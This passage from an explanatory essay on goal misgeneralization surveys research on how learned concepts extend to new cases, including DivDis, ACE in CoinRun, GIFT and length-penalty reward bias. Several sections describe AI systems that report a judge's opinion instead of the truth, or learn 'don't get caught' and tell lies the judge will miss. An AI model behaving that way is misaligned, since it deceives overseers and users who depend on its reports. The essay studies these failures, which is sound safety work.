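New technology can force such a decision. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity nearly always stopped within a short time of each other, so it made little difference which one defined death. With a ventilator, a person's heart can keep beating after their brain has permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead, and many countries now do, though some religious communities disagree. Evidence about earlier deaths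 could not have settled the question, because those deaths fitted both definitions.

Byrnes thinks that discussions of natural abstractions often overlook that judging a new technology requires judging the future world that would contain it, and that world may have different natural abstractions. An AI can also choose which of several such worlds to bring about, so it may be impossible to check in advance that a concept will stay clear in all of them.

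Values can conflict in the same way without new technology. One of Byrnes's examples is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. Suppose the person would become happier and hold more accurate beliefs, but would lose their community and something they now value more than happiness. "Is better off" has usually meant that life is going well in all these respects. Here they conflict, and a learner with exactly its designers' concept would face the same conflict.

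A person in this position can think about it for longer and arrive at an opinion, but the opinion may depend on the route. One reply to Byrnes's essay on empowerment gives a simple model. Suppose someone starts out caring equally about cats and dogs, and each new experience changes their preference half as much as the one before. Two experiences that favor cats, followed by two that favor dogs, give

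½ + ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 = 9/16 in favor of cats

If the experiences that favor dogs come first, the result is 9/16 in favor of dogs. The person has the same kinds of experience in either order, so an AI that chose the order could choose the conclusion without lying.

Some people hope that enough reflection would remove such differences. They would define what a concept should cover as whatever people would accept if they knew more and thought longer. Oliver Habryka, replying to Byrnes, considers something like this a necessary part of a good future. Other commenters think that people have conflicting desires and that reflection would not lead them to a single result. One commenter suggested combining the conclusions of many possible lines of reflection. But someone would have to decide which lines to include, perhaps leaving out those that involve drugs or brainwashing, and that decision already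 depends on values.

A person can reject some extensions of a concept without believing that exactly one is right. Byrnes calls "slavery is fine" a philosophical error, and someone can agree with him and still think several views about the fundamentalist are reasonable. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that people will have to extend their concepts to a world transformed by AI and will want AI's help with this. Such thinking can also overturn earlier judgments, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat decides that it is wrong. An observer who predicted that person's verdicts from their past ones would have been mistaken, though the person might call the change an improvement.

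Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding goals that stay precise in any future. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is precise enough, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other AIs. If an AI extended a vague concept badly, some people expect human extinction, while others expect a good future that falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans toward the more extreme failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

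The water policy raises the same problem if it changes which people come to exist. One learner might approve of it because it raises total welfare, while another might look for a particular person who is better off and find nobody. Both could have learned to apply "is better off" correctly to every scene in which someone got help.

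## What can reveal or settle the choice of concept before the cases diverge?

A designer would like to find out whether a reward model tracks smiles before it gives a high score to a swindle that leaves people smiling. The model's scores on the training cases can't show this, so the designer needs something more, such as labels for a few well-chosen new cases or evidence from inside the network. Researchers have tried both and have also worked out what is impossible without them.

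### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) studies how to train an AI to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training code without making a mistake. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think so. Both policies give the right answer on all the training code. They differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where an honest report would be most useful.

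The engineer's opinion correlates with the truth, just as smiles correlate with being better off. It is especially hard to separate from the truth, because the two agree wherever the engineer is competent, and those are the only cases where the engineer can label code well.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose that in some other situation, every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. Suppose also that the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove a lemma that the method may then produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because such an agent also performs optimally in training.

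They then apply the lemma to feedback from a judge. If the judge is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that reports the judge's opinion instead of its own beliefs. If the judge's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that maximizes its reward reports the judge's opinion, because an honest agent loses reward whenever the judge is wrong. For example, if the engineer always approves code with a certain flaw, an AI that points out the flaw gets a lower score. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

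The lemma shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. It also assumes that the method has no bias among agents that do equally well in training, but real methods do have biases. Simplicity bias and pretraining both make some concepts easier to learn than others, so a designer could try to make honesty the easiest. This might work very often without ever being certain to work.

Designers can also remove the ambiguity by giving the judge better tools. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a program that exposes subtle flaws would let the engineer label code that was previously too hard to label. But some facts will probably always be impossible to check.

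The proof also covers only feedback that depends on the agent's behavior. Feedback based on its internal representations could in principle distinguish two agents that behave identically, and Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. They also assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it is. An AI with very different concepts might have no belief that corresponds to the question.

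### Training predictors to disagree

Ordinary training produces one concept that fits the labels and gives no sign of the others. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method called DivDis that looks for several. Suppose the labeled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. The designer also has unlabeled pictures, some of which show cows on sand. DivDis trains a network with two outputs, called heads, that share most of their processing. Training minimizes

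errors on labeled pictures + λ₁ × dependence between the heads on unlabeled pictures + λ₂ × imbalance

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term. The imbalance term stops a head from calling every unlabeled picture a cow. One head can then learn to recognize the animal while the other learns to recognize the background. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the designer keeps the head that gets more of them right.

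The method measures dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that one head's answer reveals about the other's. If half the people in a set of unlabeled scenes are better off and half are smiling, with no relation between the two, then a head that detects smiles and a head that detects benefits have a mutual information of 0. Two heads that both detect smiles have 1 bit. A smile detector and its exact opposite also have 1 bit, even though that pair disagrees about every scene. Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement because a reversed smile detector still responds only to smiles.

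One test of DivDis used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, with training limited to pictures in which the background matched the bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 percent for a pair of independently trained networks. Letting a person choose between the two independent networks raised their score only to 36.0 percent, because both had learned similar concepts.

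DivDis also did well on pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a small photograph, which earlier experiments had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The photograph was the intended feature. When the digit and the photograph always went together in training, existing methods did no better than chance on new combinations, while DivDis got over 75 percent right, and one label was enough to choose the better head. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, reaching 55.0 percent on the hardest group. A rival method reached 81.1 percent on that group when its developers could tune it with information about the correlate, but 40.6 percent when they couldn't.

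### The right unlabeled cases

These results depend heavily on the unlabeled data. If no unlabeled picture shows a cow on sand, nothing in training pushes the heads to separate the cow from the grass. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues varied how often the intended feature and the correlate agreed in the unlabeled pictures. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed half the time. A related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains each new predictor to disagree with the earlier ones, worked best when the two features always conflicted.

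Each method lost up to 30 percentage points when the data moved away from its best setting. For example, the method that rewards disagreement does worse when smiles and benefits conflict in only half the unlabeled scenes, because it also pushes the second predictor to disagree with the smile detector in the other half, where the intended concept would agree with it.

The network's own biases still matter. Results were up to 20 points worse with the second-best network than with the best one. Benoit and colleagues could change the unlabeled data so that one design learned the intended feature while another guessed at random, and could then reverse the result. They assumed that someone would always choose the best predictor afterward, so these losses came from failing to produce a good candidate.

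Teney and colleagues compare what the models respond to rather than their answers. For each training picture, they calculate which small changes would most affect each model's answer and penalize models for being sensitive to the same changes. They also penalize sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural pictures. Otherwise, two models could satisfy the rule by reacting differently to meaningless noise. The more models one can train under these constraints, the more underspecified the task is.

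One of their datasets contains four features that each predict the label, so two predictors could not cover them all. But Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from training more than two. The two groups used different methods and data, so neither result establishes how many candidates a designer needs. A designer who has never seen or imagined a smiling victim may also have no unlabeled examples of one.

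### Armstrong's concept extrapolation program

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has built a research program around such problems. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define its aim as safely extending a concept or goal from one context to a more general one. They call the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when the features a learner relies on change their meaning or stop occurring together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new color. At the other, the basic categories a learner uses to describe the world change, and it may be very unclear what to do.

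The program's best-known test is much nearer the easy end. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) uses the game in which an agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Its algorithm, ACE, observed the start of 50 new levels with the coin in random places and received no rewards there. It compared these observations with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one that gave them for reaching the coin.

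The designers could then have the agent maximize the average of the two, which they call the prudent option. Alternatively, they could show a person one typical high-scoring picture for each function and ask which was right. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
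| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one choice by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent did hardly better than one that just moved right, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. With one answer from a person, the ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent did not do.

The best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. The experiment did not include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from the wrong goal and how many from poor play. The ACE agents also continued to learn in the new levels, so some of their advantage may have come from practice. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

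Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested a later version more broadly in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks where the correlate predicts every training label. This version encourages the candidates to disagree on only some of the new cases, which should help when the concepts conflict in only some of them.

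The prudent option is appealingly simple, but it depends on the goals being compatible. Suppose a case scores +1 on a concept if it is good by that concept, −1 if it is bad, and 0 if it is unclear, and the agent averages the scores. The swindler's smiling victim scores +1 on "smiles" and −1 on "is better off", so the average is 0 and the agent is indifferent to the theft. The water policy averages +½, because it scores +1 on "is better off" and 0 on "smiles". A prudent agent would therefore support the policy, but would prefer a less useful project that produced some smiles.

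### What one answer can settle

Asking a person about cases where the candidate concepts disagree uses their time efficiently. Suppose two candidates conflict on 1 percent of the unlabeled cases. A random sample of 16 cases has only a 15 percent chance of including a conflict, while a program that compares the candidates can find one immediately. In the best case, each yes-or-no answer rules out half the candidates, so three answers are enough to choose among eight.

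This works only if the intended concept is among the candidates. Otherwise, the person's answers will select whichever wrong concept matches them.

The person must also know the answer. Anyone can say whether the goal was a coin or a wall, but the engineer can't tell whether code is correct if its flaws are undetectable. Sometimes there is no answer yet, as when a policy changes which people come to exist. The designer then has to make the intended concept more precise rather than just report it, and another designer might reasonably make a different choice.

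### Putting the intent into words

People often resolve ambiguous examples by explaining what the examples have in common. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to robots. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee without passing over a laptop. The robot could learn to avoid laptops, even though the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage.

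GIFT first trains an ordinary reward function on the demonstrations. It then gives a language model descriptions of the person's movements and of movements that didn't follow the person's preference, such as the shortest path. The language model generates a one-sentence description of what the person seems to want. When the robot meets new objects, the language model uses that sentence to match them with objects from training. For example, it could match a glass of juice with the coffee and a phone with the laptop. The reward function doesn't change, and scores the new scene as if it contained the old objects.

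Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. The alternatives to GIFT included matching objects by appearance or by name, and asking the language model to match them without first stating the intent. A vision system confused a paintbrush with a scrubber, and a text system confused it with a toothbrush. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 percent on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7 percent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. It also worked on two tasks with a real robot arm.

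Stating the intent helped, but the language model had to infer it from the same ambiguous demonstrations. If someone packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook, the intent might be to pack art supplies or to pack things for making pictures. Only the first covers modeling clay. Which one the model states depends on its inductive bias, and Amin and colleagues report that the stated intent can vary unpredictably in how general it is. GIFT doesn't yet estimate its uncertainty or ask the user questions, although the researchers plan to add such questions.

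The practical advantage is that a person can read the sentence. Someone who sees "avoid laptops" will notice the mistake before the robot carries juice over a phone, and the mistake is much easier to find there than in a list of network weights. But a sentence such as "promote flourishing" can look right and still leave most hard cases undecided, and a system doesn't always follow the sentence it is given. In the experiments with movie and restaurant reviews, a model told to sort by punctuation mostly continued to sort by sentiment.

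### Testing on many requirements

Designers can write many specific requirements instead of one general statement. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops a theory of this approach. In this theory, each requirement has its own kind of test case, its own measure of error and a limit on the average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stay close to what human drivers do on ordinary roads, and another might be to avoid collisions in rare emergencies.

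Separate limits prevent success in one area from hiding failure in another. Suppose a car gets slightly better on thousands of ordinary drives but much worse at avoiding a child in the road. Its average score could rise because emergencies are rare. Under separate limits, the car would still fail the requirement for emergencies, and any improvement beyond the requirement for ordinary drives would not count.

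The theory treats the designer's requirements as a random sample from a larger collection. A designer can train on some of them and test on others, much as engineers ordinarily hold back some of their data. If each error lies between 0 and 1, one of the theorems gives a simple test:

requirements to draw = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε, with ln 2 / (2γ²) cases for each

where both numbers are rounded up. A system that exceeds more than a fraction ε of the limits by more than γ then has at most a δ chance of passing every test. If ε and δ are 5 percent and γ is 0.1, the designer needs 120 new requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases altogether. The size of the network makes no difference, provided that nobody changes the system in response to the results.

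Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for meeting the training requirements, which trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models missed, then chooses one of these models at random for each case. They prove that this meets every training requirement on average if a single model could meet them all by some margin and each round of training finds a nearly optimal model. They report no experiments, and they leave open when meeting the training requirements leads to meeting new ones.

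Random requirements can also miss the cases that distinguish two concepts. If one requirement in 200 concerns deceptive smiles, a model that tracks smiles and meets all the others would have about a 55 percent chance of passing all 120 random tests. The guarantee would still be true, because the model fails far fewer than 5 percent of the requirements. If no requirement separates smiles from benefits, the model will always pass. Variety helps only when it includes cases that separate the concepts, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels.

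### Removing one correlate can strengthen another

A designer who discovers that a reward model favors long answers might simply subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can make a language model depend more on some other correlate. They trained a small chat model to maximize

reward = the reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

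With λ at 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points. They did four training runs at each of three settings, with λ at 0, 4 and 8:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

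The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a designer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and trivia accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused both changes.

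Lamparth and colleagues attribute this partly to the way people express doubt. A phrase like "I'm not certain, but" makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A length penalty therefore further discourages such phrases. This explanation is plausible, but it may not account for the whole loss of accuracy, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 and a shorter answer also leaves less room to reason.

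It is hard to predict which correlate will take over. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had behaved badly, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Flattery nevertheless did not change significantly in the training runs with a length penalty, even though such a penalty favors shorter answers. Removing a correlate can also help. The simulated robot that learned to reach for a target improved greatly when its reward network no longer received the speed of its joints as input.

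Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, which cannot reliably detect the problem. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the language model that training starts from. Every statistic on the fixed collection is identical across the cases, including statistics that use the true quality of every answer. After training, one model improves cleanly and another improves while relying more on a new correlate. The other two get worse, one because of a new correlate and one because the correction went too far.

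To tell whether a correction has removed a bias without creating another, developers have to train models with and without it and compare what the models write, including on correlates that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show this. Even this comparison would miss correlates that nobody thought to measure.

### When to stop updating

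Each of these methods adds information at some point and then leaves the evaluator to apply what it learned. In his essay on under- and over-sculpting an AI's desires, Steve Byrnes asks how long the updates should continue. An evaluator that keeps updating on its reward signal will eventually learn the signal's errors, but if the updates stop, it has to extend a fuzzy concept to new cases without help.

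In the earlier example, 2 percent of an AI's answers were misleading and the judge caught half of them, so encoding the labels with "don't mislead people" took 0.02 more bits per label than with "don't get caught". If pretraining has made "don't mislead people" 300 bits shorter to describe, then under the compression theory the evaluator tracks it for the first 15,000 labels and then switches to "don't get caught".

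A designer who stopped at 10,000 labels would avoid the switch, but would leave it to the evaluator to classify advertisements in which every statement is true as misleading or not. The designer also can't know that the advantage is 300 bits, and so doesn't know when to stop.

The theorem about judges with learnable mistakes supports the first half of the dilemma. If an AI that maximizes its reward can identify which lies the judge will miss, it will tell those lies. The second half is less certain, because a system with enough knowledge of human discussions might extend a concept much as people would.

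An AI could update only on labels from careful investigations, much as the person predictor in Byrnes's model of compassion learns only while the senses provide evidence. Investigators who checked 200 randomly chosen answers would expect to find about four misleading ones, including two that the ordinary judge would have missed. Those two would count against the concept "don't get caught by the judge".

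The new labels would not count against "don't get caught by the investigators", because they fit that concept too. Better investigations therefore reduce the number of cases where the two concepts differ, but don't eliminate them. That may be enough for many uses, since a lie that no investigation could uncover will often also be hard for the AI to plan. It is least reassuring when the AI knows much more about a subject than any investigator.

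### What a look inside can establish

Two predictors that give the same answers may still work differently, so inspecting them can reveal a difference before they disagree on any case. Lee and colleagues did this with a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence an answer. On a single training picture, both heads gave the same label, but one responded to the handwritten digit and the other to the photograph. Someone who knew the photograph mattered could choose the right head without labeling any new pictures.

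This was an easy case because the two features occupied separate halves of the picture. The same technique could show that a reward model relies on a face, but a face can show both a smile and relief from pain. If the technique highlighted the words "cleaner water" in a description of a water policy, that would not show whether the model rewards health benefits, government projects or just a phrase that appeared in praised answers.

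Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a representation and observing the effect, as they did with the maze network's representation of the cheese. In a reward model, they could reduce the activity that seems to represent smiling and see whether the swindle's score falls. If it does, smiling contributes to that score. If it doesn't, the model may have another representation of smiles that they didn't find.

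Finding a representation of the intended concept in the model doesn't prove that the model uses it to score answers, because the model may also represent smiling and the judge's opinion and base its scores on those. Exhaustive token search avoids this problem because it measures the scores themselves, but it covers only very short answers. Even the scores can mislead researchers about an agent's behavior, as the value function's scores did in CoinRun.

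Researchers also have to decide what a representation stands for, and their evidence can fit several answers. Suppose they look for activity that distinguishes scenes where people are better off from scenes where they aren't. If everyone who is better off also smiles, they may find the representation of smiling and call it "welfare". Similarly, if they use only statements that people can check, activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones might represent what people believe.

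Researchers can correct such mistakes by testing cases where the concepts diverge. The scene with the swindled woman shows whether the supposed welfare signal tracks her smile or her loss, and researchers can run this test before they train a reward model. They need correct labels only for the test cases and can then use the signal on unlabeled cases. It is uncertain whether the signal still means the same thing there, particularly in abstract cases, which may activate different parts of the network.

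If researchers used the signal as feedback, the impossibility result would not strictly apply, because the feedback would no longer depend only on behavior. But training could then change the representation they were measuring. If they penalized activity associated with smiles, the network might start relying on a cheerful tone of voice, much as the chat model became more confident when it was penalized for length. Researchers would have to repeat the inspection after training, preferably with a method that was not used for the feedback.
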